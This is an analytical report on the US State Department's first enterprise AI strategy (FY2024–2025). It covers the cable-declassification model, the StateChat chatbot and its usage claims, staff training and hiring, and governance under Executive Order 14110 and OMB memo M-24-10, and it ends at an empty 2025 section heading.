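# The State Department's Enterprise Artificial Intelligence Strategy for Fiscal Years 2024–2025

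## Where the strategy came from and what it set out to do

The Enterprise Artificial Intelligence Strategy FY 2024–2025, subtitled "Empowering Diplomacy through Responsible AI", is the US State Department's first department-wide plan for using artificial intelligence in its own work. The 14-page document covers 1 October 2023 to 30 September 2025 and was signed by Antony Blinken, then secretary of state. In its announcement, carried by the technology and security site OODA Loop, the department described the strategy as guidance for all its staff on designing, developing, buying and applying AI.

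The strategy covers the department's bureaus in Washington and its embassies and consulates abroad. *The AI journey at State*, a 2024 Nextgov/FCW interview, puts the workforce at more than 80,000. The strategy applies to outside companies only through their contracts with the department. The detailed rules for employees are in the Foreign Affairs Manual, the department's rulebook.

### The Center for Analytics

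The Center for Analytics, the department's central office for data and applied AI, led the work. The center opened on 16 January 2020 under an acting chief data officer, Janice DeGarmo, as one of three directorates of the Office of Management Strategy and Solutions, according to FedScoop's *State Department calls new Center for Analytics a 'strategic milestone'*. It started with three data scientists and a single project, as Giorleny Altamirano Rayo, the department's chief data scientist, recalled at a public meeting about the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The transcript is *FOIA Advisory Committee Meeting* (2023), from the National Archives' Office of Government Information Services.

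Matthew Graviss became chief data officer in December 2020, after 13 years in leadership posts at the Department of Homeland Security. In 2023 he also took on the new job of chief AI officer, and his title became Chief Data and AI Officer. He told Nextgov/FCW that one person should hold both jobs because other offices would ask his team for an AI model, but the data would not be ready when his team asked for it.

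Graviss (2023), in *Testimony of U.S. Department of State Chief Data & AI Officer (CDAO)*, counted over 350 requests for help in three years and projects with over 48 bureaus and offices, most of them in direct support of foreign policy. These figures measure demand for the Center's services but not how many projects changed a decision, for which there are only examples. At COP27, the 2022 United Nations climate conference, a data scientist in the American delegation modelled the effects of other countries' proposals during the talks. The Bureau of Conflict and Stabilization Operations used computer vision on commercial satellite images to document war crimes in Ukraine.

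Graviss gave this testimony on 15 November 2023 beside Nathaniel Fick, the ambassador-at-large who ran the Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy. In the hearing record, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *U.S. Leadership on Artificial Intelligence in an Era of Strategic Competition* (2024), Fick explained that his team dealt with foreign governments, international bodies and industry on matters such as the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, while Graviss's team put AI to use inside the department. The 2023 strategy covers only that internal work, though both men argued that the United States would have more influence abroad if it used AI responsibly at home.

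The Center has since moved to the State Department's IT bureau, Diplomatic Technology. In a 2026 job notice, the department recruits for the "Diplomatic Technology Center for Analytics". The Center is missing from the list of offices under the bureau's principal deputy chief information officer in the department's *Bureau of Diplomatic Technology (DT)* (2025), a manual chapter dated 2 May 2025. The new name appears on the department's *Data Informed Diplomacy* web page, alongside a notice that the successor strategy was still in preparation. Unless the manual was out of date, the move took place between May and the end of September 2025. That would fit the reorganization in the department's *Congressional Notification Transmittal Letter* (2025), under which the department planned to gather most IT work into a few management bureaus, including Diplomatic Technology.

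Graviss left in February 2025, according to BABL AI's *U.S. Department of State Unveils Groundbreaking AI Strategy*, a company blog post and a fairly weak source. If that date is right, the strategy lost its leader more than half a year before its term ended. By April 2026, FedScoop had identified Amy Ritualo as the acting Chief Data and AI Officer.

### From a data plan to an AI plan

The AI strategy grew out of the department's first Enterprise Data Strategy, a three-year plan issued in 2021 that called for concentrating on two departmental priorities every six months. Blinken told staff at the time that the department had vast and varied data sets but had not done well enough at getting them to employees in a timely and useful form. The State Department's *Piloting Machine Learning for Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Requests* (2023), a slide deck for the same FOIA meeting, includes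 his remarks. The department later extended the data strategy to the end of fiscal year 2025, so that it expired together with the AI strategy.

Both plans were part of Blinken's modernization agenda, which he began in 2021 to update the department's tools and skills. Fick's cyberspace bureau also came out of it. The department issued a data policy in December 2022 and, in April 2023, its first AI policy, 20 FAM 201, which the Center had written.

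The department already had an AI policy when it developed the strategy. In a written answer to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Graviss said that the policy gave employees a framework for using AI responsibly, and that the strategy would identify places in the department's routine work where AI could save effort.

### What the department was already doing: declassifying cables

The State Department had found one such place before it published the strategy: the declassification review of old cables, the formal messages between Washington and posts abroad. Under Executive Order 13526, classified records of permanent historical value are automatically declassified after 25 years unless a reviewer finds a reason to exempt them. Each year, reviewers therefore worked through roughly 100,000 cables on a screen, clicking "declassify" on nearly all of them. The number of cables was about to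 grow severalfold, and millions of classified emails would need review after that.

Eric Stein, the official responsible for the department's records, proposed a machine-learning pilot as his project for a training course on AI for senior officials. The pilot ran from October 2022 to January 2023 with five data scientists. They took cables from 1995 and 1996 that people had already reviewed and trained a model to find the patterns that distinguished them by the reviewers' decisions. Then they ran the model on cables from 1997. Reviewers also went through the 1997 cables by hand, which let the team check the model's results.

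For each cable the model produces a score from 0 to 1. A score near 0 means that the cable resembles those that reviewers declassified in the past, and a score near 1 means that it resembles those they kept secret. The team then chose two cutoffs, which yield three possible outputs. The State Department reported these results for the 78,023 cables in the 1997 test:

| Output | Score | Cables | Conflicts with the human decision |
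|---|---|---|---|
| Declassify | Below 0.01 | 48,707 | 346 (0.71%) |
| Keep classified | Above 0.90 | 883 | 164 (18.57%) |
| No decision | In between | 28,433 | None possible |

Human reviewers read every cable in the undecided group. Stein told the OGIS meeting that they would also read every cable marked to stay classified, since there were so few. They check a random sample of the large "declassify" group, and there is a final check for private information before anything goes online.

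Graviss told the Senate that this tool was over 97 percent accurate and over 60 percent faster than manual review alone, even after counting the time for human oversight. The pilot slides list its accuracy as 98.97 percent.

The slides compare that number with a baseline of 96.53 percent, the accuracy the department would have achieved by declassifying every cable without reading any. But the baseline covers all 78,023 cables, while the model's score covers only the 49,590 on which it gave a confident answer, presumably the easier ones. Declassifying all of those 49,590 would have been right about 97.9 percent of the time, so the model's margin over that approach is about one percentage point.

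The bigger problem is that accuracy counts all mistakes equally, even though some do more harm. If the model wrongly marks a cable to stay secret, a person reads it and the public waits a little longer. But a cable wrongly marked for release may slip past the sample check, and nobody can recall it once it is online. Reviewers had kept about 2,700 of the 1997 cables classified. The model marked 346 of these for release, or roughly one in eight, in the same test where its overall accuracy was 99 percent.

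The team partly allowed for this. The model marked a cable for release only if it scored within 0.01 of the bottom of the scale, but kept it classified if it scored within 0.10 of the top. A stricter lower cutoff would let fewer secrets through and leave more cables for people to read.

Jason Baron, a University of Maryland professor on the FOIA committee, pointed out at the OGIS meeting that a 2 percent error rate across a million documents means 20,000 errors, one of which could end up in the *Washington Post*. Stein answered that people make mistakes too, and asked whether the department should release nothing. His colleague David Kirby, who managed the electronic archive, replied more convincingly that when reviewers rechecked the cables on which model and human had disagreed, in many cases they sided with the model. Some of the 346 were therefore probably not errors, although Kirby gave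 no count. Delay is also risky, because a cable that nobody reviews by the deadline is declassified anyway, even if it contains secrets.

There is less evidence for the claim about speed. The closest figure in the slides is "potential work saved" of 63.56 percent, which measures the share of cables that got a confident answer, not staff hours. The cables left for people are likely to be the slow ones, so the share of time saved could well be smaller.

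The tool's accuracy also became harder to know once it went into regular use. The department did not repeat the full manual review for the 121,536 cables from 1998, since avoiding that review was the tool's purpose, and the slides have question marks where the error rates would go. By June 2024 the model had processed 450,000 cables. The State Department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024) reports that the model cut the volume left for human review by 80 percent, up from just over 60, but gives no error rate beside that figure. Stein had admitted in 2023 that the model was poor at spotting cables that another agency needed to see before release, and the department was still working on this weakness.

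Stein said cables were a good place to start because they all have the same format, but he warned against concluding from the pilot's success alone that AI would work for everything.

### When Blinken signed it

At that same meeting, on 7 September 2023, Altamirano Rayo announced that the department would launch its AI strategy "next month". Later sources differ slightly on when it was signed and released. The cover is dated October 2023. MeriTalk's *State Dept Unveils Inaugural AI Strategy to Modernize Diplomacy* gives the release date as 9 November. In his written testimony of 15 November, Graviss said Blinken had signed the strategy "just last week", but he told the committee in person that day that Blinken had "released" it the week before. A year later he told Nextgov/FCW that it had been signed in October.

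The simplest reading is that Blinken signed the strategy in October, the department published it on 9 November, and the written testimony conflated the two events. A signature in early November would also fit what Graviss told the Senate, but it would mean that the cover and his later recollection were slightly wrong. The date matters a little because President Biden issued Executive Order 14110 on AI on 30 October, and an October signature would have left the drafters almost no time to respond to the order's final text.

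### The vision and the goals

The strategy's vision statement commits the department to using trustworthy AI fully, responsibly and securely to advance American diplomacy and shape how countries will practice statecraft. The strategy sets four goals, each with three objectives. The names below come from the department's web page and from OrangeSlices AI, a site about government contracting that reproduced the text of the objectives.

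| Goal | Objectives |
|---|---|
| 1. Leverage Secure AI Infrastructure | 1.1 Enable AI Technology Integration<br>1.2 Fully Utilize Infrastructure for AI Adoption at Department Scale<br>1.3 Modernize Acquisition of AI Tools |
| 2. Foster a Culture that Embraces AI Technology | 2.1 Provide AI Training and Support Services<br>2.2 Develop New Opportunities for AI Talent<br>2.3 Promote Responsible AI Use |
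| 3. Ensure AI is Applied Responsibly | 3.1 Establish and Maintain AI Governance and Policy<br>3.2 Broker Appropriate Access to AI-ready Data<br>3.3 Facilitate Data Quality Assurance |
| 4. Innovate | 4.1 Identify Opportunity<br>4.2 Facilitate Responsible Experimentation<br>4.3 Scale Successes |

Two of the third goal's three objectives concern data, so the goal is less about ethics than its title suggests. Graviss, summarizing the goals for the Senate, described one of them as "high-quality data assets", which shows how much of the 2021 data strategy carried over.

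None of the twelve objectives has its own numerical target or deadline, although the strategy promises "measurable advancement" within two years. The numerical targets were in a separate federal performance goal, *Data-Informed Diplomacy*, which Graviss also led. These included doubling the department's number of domestic data experts and setting up a dozen data programs at posts abroad by 30 September 2025.

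## Infrastructure, workforce and new uses of AI

### Goal 1: secure systems and faster purchasing

Goal 1 was about getting AI tools onto the department's own systems. In the text that OrangeSlices AI reproduced, the department promised staff broad access to open-source, commercial and custom-built tools on its cloud services. Access controls were to follow "zero trust" principles, under which the system checks users and devices each time they ask for something, even if they are already inside the network. Much of this work fell to the IT bureau, then called Information Resource Management and now Diplomatic Technology. Purchasing officials and the Chief Data and AI Officer were to shorten the process for buying tools while keeping the existing security checks.

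Suppose an embassy wants to subscribe to a commercial service that transcribes meetings. The service runs in the vendor's cloud, so it must pass FedRAMP, a government-wide security review of cloud products whose results any agency can reuse. The Information Technology Change Control Board, which decides what hardware and software may go onto the department's network, must then approve it. Finally, a senior official must sign an authorization to operate, formally accepting the remaining risk of running this system with this kind of data. The department also planned to check vendors' claims and to write new security and transparency terms into its contracts.

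By September 2024, any AI product needed approval from both the Center for Analytics and the Bureau of Diplomatic Technology, according to *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10* (Graviss, 2024), which the department sent to the White House budget office. A bureau or post also had to try the department's shared tools before buying a new one. Sharing tools makes oversight easier, because the department can withdraw a faulty one from everyone at once, but these requirements can also make an embassy wait longer for a tool it needs.

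Almost a year into the strategy, the compliance plan still listed the small number of approved tools as a barrier to using AI. The department was planning an "AI Marketplace" where offices could quickly get tools that had already passed review. The plan gives no figures for how long approvals took, so it is hard to tell whether purchasing got faster.

StateChat, the department's internal generative AI chatbot, provides better evidence of how long the security work takes. The *Department of State Generative AI Playbook* (2026), a guide for other agencies based on the project, puts the time needed for StateChat's authorization at about a year. The team wanted a "High" authorization under FISMA, the federal information security law, which is the level for systems where a breach could do severe damage. A lower level would have been simpler, but it would have kept the chatbot from handling cables,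 internal reports and other sensitive material, which make up much of what diplomats work on.

The team reduced the effect of the delay in two ways. It obtained a conditional authorization, which let development continue into wider testing. It also wrote the security controls and contracts to cover a whole platform, so later applications could use them. Staff have since used the platform for more than 120 projects of their own, including crisis-management tools. In Nextgov/FCW's *State's AI chatbot journey started with collaboration* (2024), a department official argued that bringing security in early speeds up the business process. That seems right for the later projects, which could presumably avoid much of the year-long delay, though StateChat still had to go through it.

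An approved tool may also be withdrawn later. On 27 February 2026, President Trump directed agencies to drop Anthropic's products after the company's dispute with the Pentagon over guardrails on its technology. StateChat was then running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. By 3 March the department was moving it to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 "for now", according to a memo quoted in Free Malaysia Today's *US state department switches to OpenAI, phasing out Anthropic* (2026). Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026) confirmed the change from an internal document.

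The shared platform let the department replace the model under its chatbot within days, but it had to accept an older one. Defense One's *StateChat users move to older AI model as State dumps Anthropic* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1's training data ended in May 2024, 13 months earlier than Claude's. Perhaps the department chose GPT-4.1 because it had already cleared that model.

### Goal 2: training and hiring

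Under Goal 2, the Foreign Service Institute, the department's training school, was to lead the development of AI courses at several levels, with incentives for taking them. The courses were to serve technical and non-technical staff and cover the risks of AI as well as its uses. The department also promised support sessions and new jobs for data scientists, operations researchers and IT specialists.

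Employees had taken 62,000 hours of training in data analysis and AI by the time Graviss testified in November 2023, an average of only about 47 minutes each across a workforce of 80,000. The department had published the strategy just days earlier, so those hours are a starting point and don't measure its results.

The institute then added an introductory course on AI and ChatGPT, and the department planned a workshop on practical uses for October 2024. It also added AI to its mandatory annual counterintelligence training and to regular courses for new hires. An internal website, AI.State, offered short videos and a collection of examples that employees could search by role. On 28 June 2024 Blinken appeared at a staff event on AI, which Graviss opened by calling the technology a cornerstone of the department's strategy, according to the State Department's transcript, *A Conversation on Artificial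 Intelligence (AI) at State* (2024).

By October 2026 the department had trained roughly 55,000 people in two years of introducing staff to generative AI. The figure comes from Nextgov/FCW's *How the State Department is Putting AI to Work*, a page promoting a webcast sponsored by the technology companies F5 and Carahsoft. That would be more than two-thirds of the workforce. It cannot be compared with the earlier figure of 62,000, which counts hours rather than people. It may also count someone who watched a short video the same as someone who took a full course.

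StateChat had over 62,000 users by June 2026, so if both figures are right, at least 7,000 of them had not been trained.

The department's main hiring innovation was the bureau chief data officer, a senior specialist who leads data and AI work inside one bureau, close to the people making policy. The program began in September 2022, a year before the strategy, according to FedScoop's *State Department aims for total of 52 bureau chief data officers*. Fifteen officers had joined by 1 September 2024. Farakh Khan of the Center for Analytics told FedScoop that the 14 officers then in place covered about a quarter of the bureaus, and that the department wanted 52 within five years. That would take seven or eight hires a year, only slightly more than the department had managed in the program's first two years.

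Khan's best example of these officers' work came from the Bureau of International Organization Affairs, which saved more than 600 hours by partly automating a yearly report to Congress on American contributions to international organizations. The bureau also built an AI application that checks draft UN resolutions for problematic language, which staff would otherwise do by hand.

The department recruited data scientists through other routes. In December 2023 the Center advertised for them across the department under a direct-hire authority, which lets an agency skip parts of the usual competitive process. The resulting list of applicants expired in August 2024, and personnel officials were preparing another the next month. Embassies also got a standard job description for hiring data scientists locally. The compliance plan does not include the number of people hired through these routes.

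### Goal 4: from an idea to daily use

The three objectives of Goal 4 set out a sequence in which employees find a task that AI might help with, then try AI on it in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment for low-stakes experiments on controlled data. Before the tool goes into regular use with access to the department's data, testers must show that it is accurate, safe and reliable, and that its benefits outweigh its risks. The department scales it up only after that. The department planned to gather suggestions from staff forums, bureau chief data officers and outside partners, and promised to look for new funding.

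The Center for Analytics already had a method for the early steps, called a campaign, in which a team of users, technical staff and policy staff worked on one problem for six months. It ran twelve campaigns before StateChat. In one, a team used AI to digitize, translate and extract data from more than 115,000 documents so the department could meet new accounting rules for leases. According to the playbook, that campaign saved 76,500 hours and avoided $6 million in costs.

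Graviss told Nextgov/FCW that he and Kelly Fletcher, the chief information officer, had also begun by using publicly available tools on public data, for example to summarize news coverage. Staff could get used to AI this way while the department prepared its secure systems and its own data.

StateChat was the first generative AI chatbot that the department built for sensitive but unclassified information. It had a large volume of text to work with, since staff produced an average of 6,300 cables a day in 2023. The project was partly funded by the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund within the General Services Administration that pays for agencies' IT projects outside the normal budget cycle. The fund invested $18.2 million, starting in May 2024. Its status page for the project, *Increasing diplomacy through generative AI*, lists the full sum as obligated and repayment at 40 percent,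 and reports no delays or cost overruns.

About 150 people, including cybersecurity staff and experienced AI users, took part in the first round of testing, known as alpha. The prototype allowed each tester a single conversation, which it deleted after 24 hours. It took hours to process an uploaded document and had no connection to internal systems. The testers quickly made clear that they most wanted document uploads and access to the department's own data.

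Alongside these users, a separate team tested StateChat for ten categories of risk specific to diplomatic work. Other testers checked its accuracy, security and accessibility for people with disabilities.

In the next stage, beta, StateChat grew from 150 to 8,000 users in five months, under the slogan "StateChat is in beta, and it shows". To decide what to build next, the team held an exercise called Thunderdome. The team gathered requests from about 800 survey responses, 22 interviews with heavy users and other channels, then had users vote on a shortlist. It built a six-month plan around the ten most popular requests.

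Smith (2026), in *State Department Publishes Generative AI Playbook Built Around StateChat Rollout*, reports that the number of StateChat users rose from 12,000 to 23,000 in the first quarter of live operation and passed 62,000 by June 2026. That is over three-quarters of the workforce, although it may include people who tried the chatbot only once. The department also cites 98 percent adoption. According to MeriTalk's *State Dept Releases GenAI Playbook*, this is the share of diplomatic posts where StateChat is in use, so a post with one user could count the same as a post with five hundred.

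The department's use of AI has also spread beyond tasks such as summarizing the news. In June 2025 it told staff in a cable that StateChat would help pick the members of the Foreign Service Selection Boards, which decide on promotions. Reuters' *US State Department cable says agency using AI to help staff* (2025) describes the cable and adds that the chatbot works with technology from Palantir and Microsoft.

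StateChat followed the strategy's sequence only roughly. The team tested safety and performance before opening the chatbot to thousands of people, but it did not survey users on time savings until August 2025, when StateChat was already in general use. The sandboxes also differed from those in the strategy. The department set up its platform so that experiments, once authorized, could use real operational data from the start. This makes tests more realistic, but a mistake can expose real information.

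Some of the newer tools did not need a large central project. The Foreign Service Journal's *Leading from the Edge* (2026) describes a six-hour hackathon in which ten teams of diplomats built ten usable training tools, including chatbots for practicing negotiation. They used software the department already had and needed no developers. The article argues that the people closest to the work are producing the most important innovation, and it calls Google's Gemini, which staff can use through the department's Google Workspace, one of the best investments. This is a fair challenge to spending $18.2 million on a central project, but training exercises seldom need the sensitive internal data that made StateChat slow and expensive to build.

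### The playbook

The department had promised the Technology Modernization Fund a guide for other agencies, and it published the Generative AI Playbook in July 2026. According to Nextgov/FCW's *State department releases playbook for generative AI* (2026), the playbook advises agencies to settle governance first, run small pilots, build one shared platform for many products, widen access gradually, and decide in advance when testing ends. The Department of Homeland Security had already released such a guide in 2025.

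The playbook divides the work into seven stages. Groundwork takes two to three years, the alpha and beta stages take four to six months each, and the launch takes four to six weeks. Encouraging people to use the tool then takes six to eight months, adding more advanced functions takes four to six months, and measuring the effects takes six to eight weeks.

Done one after another, these would take between three and a half and five and a half years, while the 2023 strategy covered only two. The department was able to give its staff a chatbot within those two years because much of the groundwork dated from the 2021 data strategy. An agency starting from nothing would probably take longer.

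The playbook's next step is to have several AI agents work together on longer jobs. Agents are programs that carry out tasks with some independence. A specialized tool that answers questions about the Foreign Affairs Manual already runs in the background of StateChat.

### How much time does StateChat save?

The largest claims appear in the Technology Modernization Fund's *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work*. According to this page, users save an average of two hours a week, and the most common uses together save 20,000 hours a week. The projection for 2026 is nearly 2 million hours, worth $94 million. The page does not show how these figures relate to one another, but converting them to yearly totals helps:

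| Claim | Hours per year |
|---|---|
| 2 hours a week for all 62,000 users | About 6.4 million |
| 20,000 hours a week across the top uses | About 1 million |
| Projection for 2026 | Nearly 2 million |

The first line is over three times the projection, so the Fund cannot be assuming that every user saves two hours a week. About 19,000 people saving that much would reach 2 million hours. That is less than a third of all users and could well be the number who use StateChat regularly. The 20,000 hours cover only the top uses, so other uses might supply the remaining million. So all three claims can be true, but only under assumptions that the Fund doesn't state.

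The two-hour average probably comes from a survey that the department ran from 26 August to 26 September 2025, since both accounts say that 96 percent of users would recommend the tool. But Smith reports the survey result as 1.6 hours per week *per task*. The Fund may have rounded that up or added together several tasks for each person. If it only rounded, the true average is a fifth lower.

The survey cannot support a projection for the whole department. About 3,700 employees started it, and 2,706 gave usable answers. Participation was voluntary, and people who like a tool are more likely to answer questions about it. The department warned that statistical inference from the results is not appropriate.

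The hours are also users' own estimates. Department policy requires a person to check everything that generative AI produces, and it is unclear whether users subtracted the time this takes. Some of the regular users who saw no savings blamed poor answers, weak links to their other systems and the time they spent checking. Everyone answered before the switch to an older model in March 2026, so the projection for that year may rest on experience with a different chatbot.

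A saving of two hours a week is still plausible. The Foreign Service Journal cites a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis study in which AI users reported saving 5.4 percent of their time, or about 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. Those figures are also self-reported, so the agreement is only weak evidence.

The $94 million works out to about $47 per saved hour. It is more than five times what the Fund invested, but the department received none of it in cash, and the real value of the saved time depends on how employees use it. According to the Fund's page, they now spend more time on analysis and building relationships, but the page gives no figure.

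### The targets for September 2025

The table shows the main targets in the State Department's *Data-Informed Diplomacy* performance goal and the last reported progress on each:

| Target | Last reported progress |
|---|---|
| Double in-person training hours | No figure for in-person hours |
| Double the number of domestic data experts | No total; 15 bureau chief data officers by September 2024 |
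| Train ambassadors and their deputies | Data modules in seminars for new ambassadors by November 2023 |
| Set up a dozen data programs at posts abroad | No figure |
| Double the use of shared analytics systems | No figure |
| Save work through AI and AI pilots | Estimates for the declassification tool and StateChat |
| Publish the first AI strategy | Done in November 2023 |

The web page for the goal gives no starting numbers, so even a final count of data experts would not show whether the department had doubled their number. The page is now in an archive of Biden administration material that the government no longer updates.

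Congress may have a better record for diplomatic posts abroad, because a statute reproduced in Congress.wiki's *Post Data and AI Pilot Program* requires the secretary of state to send congressional committees a plan for hiring data and AI officers at those posts, and then to report every year.

The latest overall assessment is from March 2025, nearly seven months before the deadline. In *Improving Data Utilization in Diplomacy*, an essay for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, Chen (2025) found that the department was largely meeting its data goals on training, hiring and AI use cases, but gave no numbers to support this. Chen was less sure that the work had changed how people do their jobs. The department had reached its target for the number of available data sets, but it was unclear how much anyone used them. Many of its systems could not exchange data, much information sat in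 PDFs that needed processing first, and bureaus still had too few data scientists who knew their subject.

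## Governance and the link to Executive Order 14110

### Goal 3: policy and data

Goal 3, "Ensure AI is Applied Responsibly", set out how the department would control the AI tools it planned to spread under the other goals. Under Objective 3.1, the department promised to manage each tool's risks, including those to privacy, cybersecurity and record-keeping, for as long as staff used it. The text that OrangeSlices AI reproduced includes internal audits, procedures for recalibrating or retiring faulty tools, and legal and policy review of new uses.

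It also includes minimum practices for rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI, which were federal terms for AI whose output could significantly affect people's rights or safety. The Responsible AI Official, who works under the Chief Data and AI Officer, was to decide which of the department's uses belonged in either category.

The rules are in 20 FAM 201, the AI chapter of the Foreign Affairs Manual. They govern AI use cases, each of which is one application of AI to one task and has an owner who must follow the rules. Regulating uses makes more sense than regulating models, because the same translation model does little harm when an analyst skims foreign newspapers with it but could do a lot of harm when a consular officer relies on it to understand a visa applicant.

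Objective 3.2 aimed to get data to the people who need it. The department planned to make its own data, and data from other agencies and outside suppliers, available through an internal platform called Data.State. Agreements would require vendors to follow the department's rules on data use. Chen found that many systems still could not exchange data in March 2025, which suggests that this objective was far from being met.

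Under Objective 3.3, data should be well documented, secure and sufficiently free of missing, inconsistent or wrong entries. The department planned to check this for each use case and show users the results. Data quality matters for the declassification model, for example, because the model would also have learned from any past inconsistency in how reviewers treated similar cables.

Goal 3 had no deadlines or penalties of its own. Federal rules supplied both, and some of those rules were older than the strategy.

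### Federal duties before the order

President Trump's Executive Order 13960, from December 2020, set principles for trustworthy AI in government. It required agencies to name a responsible official and publish a yearly inventory of their AI use cases. Congress wrote the inventory requirement into law two years later, in the Advancing American AI Act, so a president can't end it just by revoking the order.

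According to an archived State Department web page, the department had named Joel Nantais, then its chief data scientist, as Responsible AI Official by March 2023, shortly before it issued 20 FAM 201. Graviss testified in November 2023 that the department had updated its inventory and put together a "Responsible AI toolkit" within the previous year.

The State Department's inventory (2025) includes some modest tools. The Bureau of Political-Military Affairs listed one that pulls country names and dates from long agreements and another that sorts countries into tiers by grouping those with similar data. A mistake in either could mislead an analyst, but neither seems to decide anything about a particular person.

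### What Executive Order 14110 required

President Biden's order of 30 October 2023 gave the secretary of state specific duties that mostly concerned work abroad. The secretary was to lead talks with allies on AI and help publish a playbook on AI in global development (Federal Register, 2023). For AI inside the department, State had much the same duties as other agencies. It had to train its staff and use special hiring authorities to recruit AI specialists, and the White House budget office would specify its other duties.

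The budget office did so on 28 March 2024 in memorandum M-24-10. Its director, Young (2024), in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, gave large agencies these main duties:

| Duty | Deadline | State Department's position |
|---|---|---|
| Name a chief AI officer | 27 May 2024 | Graviss had the job by November 2023 |
| Convene a governance board chaired by a deputy secretary | 27 May 2024 | The Enterprise Governance Board took this role |
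| Publish a compliance plan | 24 September 2024 | Published on 23 September |
| Apply minimum safeguards to risky AI or stop using it | 1 December 2024 | Detailed guidance still in draft in September |
| Publish an AI strategy | 28 March 2025 | Published in November 2023 |
| Publish an inventory of uses | Every year | Already doing so |

The most demanding requirements were the safeguards for rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI. Before using such a tool, an agency had to write an impact assessment, test the tool in realistic conditions and have someone who had not helped develop it review the results. Once the tool was in use, the agency had to monitor it, train its operators and review the risks at least once a year. The agency could not use the tool if the expected benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks.

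Rights-impacting AI required further safeguards. The agency had to check whether the tool worked worse for some demographic groups and consult the people it affected. It also had to tell people when it had used AI to help reach a decision against them. Where practicable, it had to let people appeal to a human and opt out of the AI.

Under M-24-10, a chief AI officer could waive a safeguard that would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. The memo also excluded AI that forms part of a national security system, a legal category that includes systems for classified information. The declassification model works on classified cables, so the safeguards may never have applied to it.

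### Did the strategy carry out the order?

The department announced in early September, before the order was issued, that the strategy was almost ready, so the strategy probably did not begin as a response to the order, although the two came out within ten days of each other. The department's AI policy was also six months older than the order. In his testimony, Graviss praised the order but described the strategy as a milestone in Blinken's modernization agenda.

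Objective 3.1 of the strategy already uses the terms "rights- and safety-impacting AI" and "minimum risk-management practices", which M-24-10 would define five months later. Objective 4.1 mentions a "CAIO Council", apparently the council of chief AI officers that Executive Order 14110 set up. Given the dates, the strategy is unlikely to have taken these terms from the finished text of either the order or M-24-10.

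The department could have borrowed from the draft of M-24-10. OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024) dates that draft to 1 November 2023, eight days before the department published its strategy. Either the department's drafters saw the White House texts before their release, which would be normal for rules that agencies must follow, or they changed their own text in the last few days. The first seems more likely if Blinken signed the strategy in October.

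The department probably wrote the strategy with the order in mind, but not because of it. The order's influence is easier to see in the later compliance plan, where Graviss tied new standard job descriptions for AI specialists directly to the order.

The plan also presented the 2023 strategy as meeting the strategy requirement and mentioned no new strategy. But M-24-10 called for an assessment of the agency's "AI maturity", meaning its capacity to adopt AI successfully and responsibly, and a forecast of its staffing needs, and the 2023 strategy's twelve objectives include neither.

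### Who oversaw AI in the department

By September 2024 the department had three governing bodies for AI, with the owners of individual use cases below them:

| Body | Led by | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise Governance Board | Deputy secretary for management and resources; Chief Data and AI Officer as vice chair on AI | Discusses strategic issues and advises on department-wide decisions |
| Enterprise Data and AI Council | Chief Data and AI Officer | Sets policy and standards; accountable for carrying out the data and AI strategies |
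| AI Steering Committee | Responsible AI Official and the chief information security officer | Identifies risks, monitors AI projects and advises the other two bodies |

The board's nine voting members are the department's top leaders, and M-24-10 required only two meetings a year. Most of the detailed work therefore fell to the Steering Committee, where 18 offices have a vote. These include the Office of Civil Rights, the Office of the Legal Adviser and the bureau responsible for human rights, so staff who look for legal and ethical problems had a say before a question reached the board.

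It is unclear when the Steering Committee began. Graviss told the Senate in November 2023 that the department had launched it, but according to the compliance plan, which he also prepared, the department established it in 2024. Perhaps the committee met informally at first and received its formal membership and duties the next year. The 2023 date has better support because the strategy, also from that year, mentions the committee by name.

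A more serious problem was how much depended on the Chief Data and AI Officer. He chaired the council, was to approve risky uses and could waive safeguards, while also running the Center for Analytics, which promoted AI and built many of the tools. M-24-10 allowed a chief AI officer's own staff to review a tool if they had not worked on it. This was practical because the Center had much of the department's expertise, but it meant that the developers' colleagues could review the Center's own tools.

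### One risky use, from inventory to termination

If the Bureau of Consular Affairs wanted a model to score passport applications for likely fraud, M-24-10 would require it to consider whether the score would be a "principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or access to an essential service. The score probably would be if officials usually refused applicants with high scores. If it only determined which files an officer read first, the bureau could argue that the model is not rights-impacting, although a long delay can also harm applicants.

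The department would check that answer during the yearly inventory. The Center for Analytics asks every office for its use cases, and the Chief Data and AI Officer verifies each entry with its owner. Department leaders then clear the list for publication. Exempt uses, such as those in national security systems, stay off the public list and appear only in aggregate numbers.

Under the compliance plan, the bureau would also need the Chief Data and AI Officer's approval before using the model. It would have to complete the impact assessment and tests, compare error rates between groups of applicants, and arrange for notices and appeals. Once the model was running, the owner would certify every year that it still met the requirements, and would report any significant change to the model or how staff used it.

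If the Chief Data and AI Officer or the Steering Committee found that the model did not comply with the rules, the owner would have to shut it down. The owner could restart it only after the Center approved a compliance plan.

This sequence is sensible, but it depends heavily on the owner. The bureau that wants the model first judges whether it is risky and later certifies its own compliance. An owner who believes the score only "assists" officers might not ask for approval, and the mistake could go unnoticed until the next inventory.

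### What was actually in force

Most of that procedure was still only planned in September 2024. The inventory was in operation, but the compliance plan describes approval, certification and termination as steps that owners "will be required" to take. Less than ten weeks before the federal deadline, the department was still drafting its guidance on rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI for the Foreign Affairs Manual. The department also had no criteria of its own for granting waivers.

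The main safeguard already in force was human review of all generative AI output, whoever the audience was. Guidance from January 2024 covered what staff could use public AI tools for, what information they had to keep out of them, and what records they had to keep. The department also had an independent team to test AI systems and monitor their performance.

Human review is a good rule for a chatbot that drafts memos, but it cannot replace the missing guidance. M-24-10 warns of automation bias, the tendency to favor a machine's suggestions and overlook evidence against them. An officer who sees a high fraud score may check the file and still give the score too much weight. Finding out whether the model is wrong more often for some applicants than for others takes testing across many cases.

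### How the rules changed in 2025

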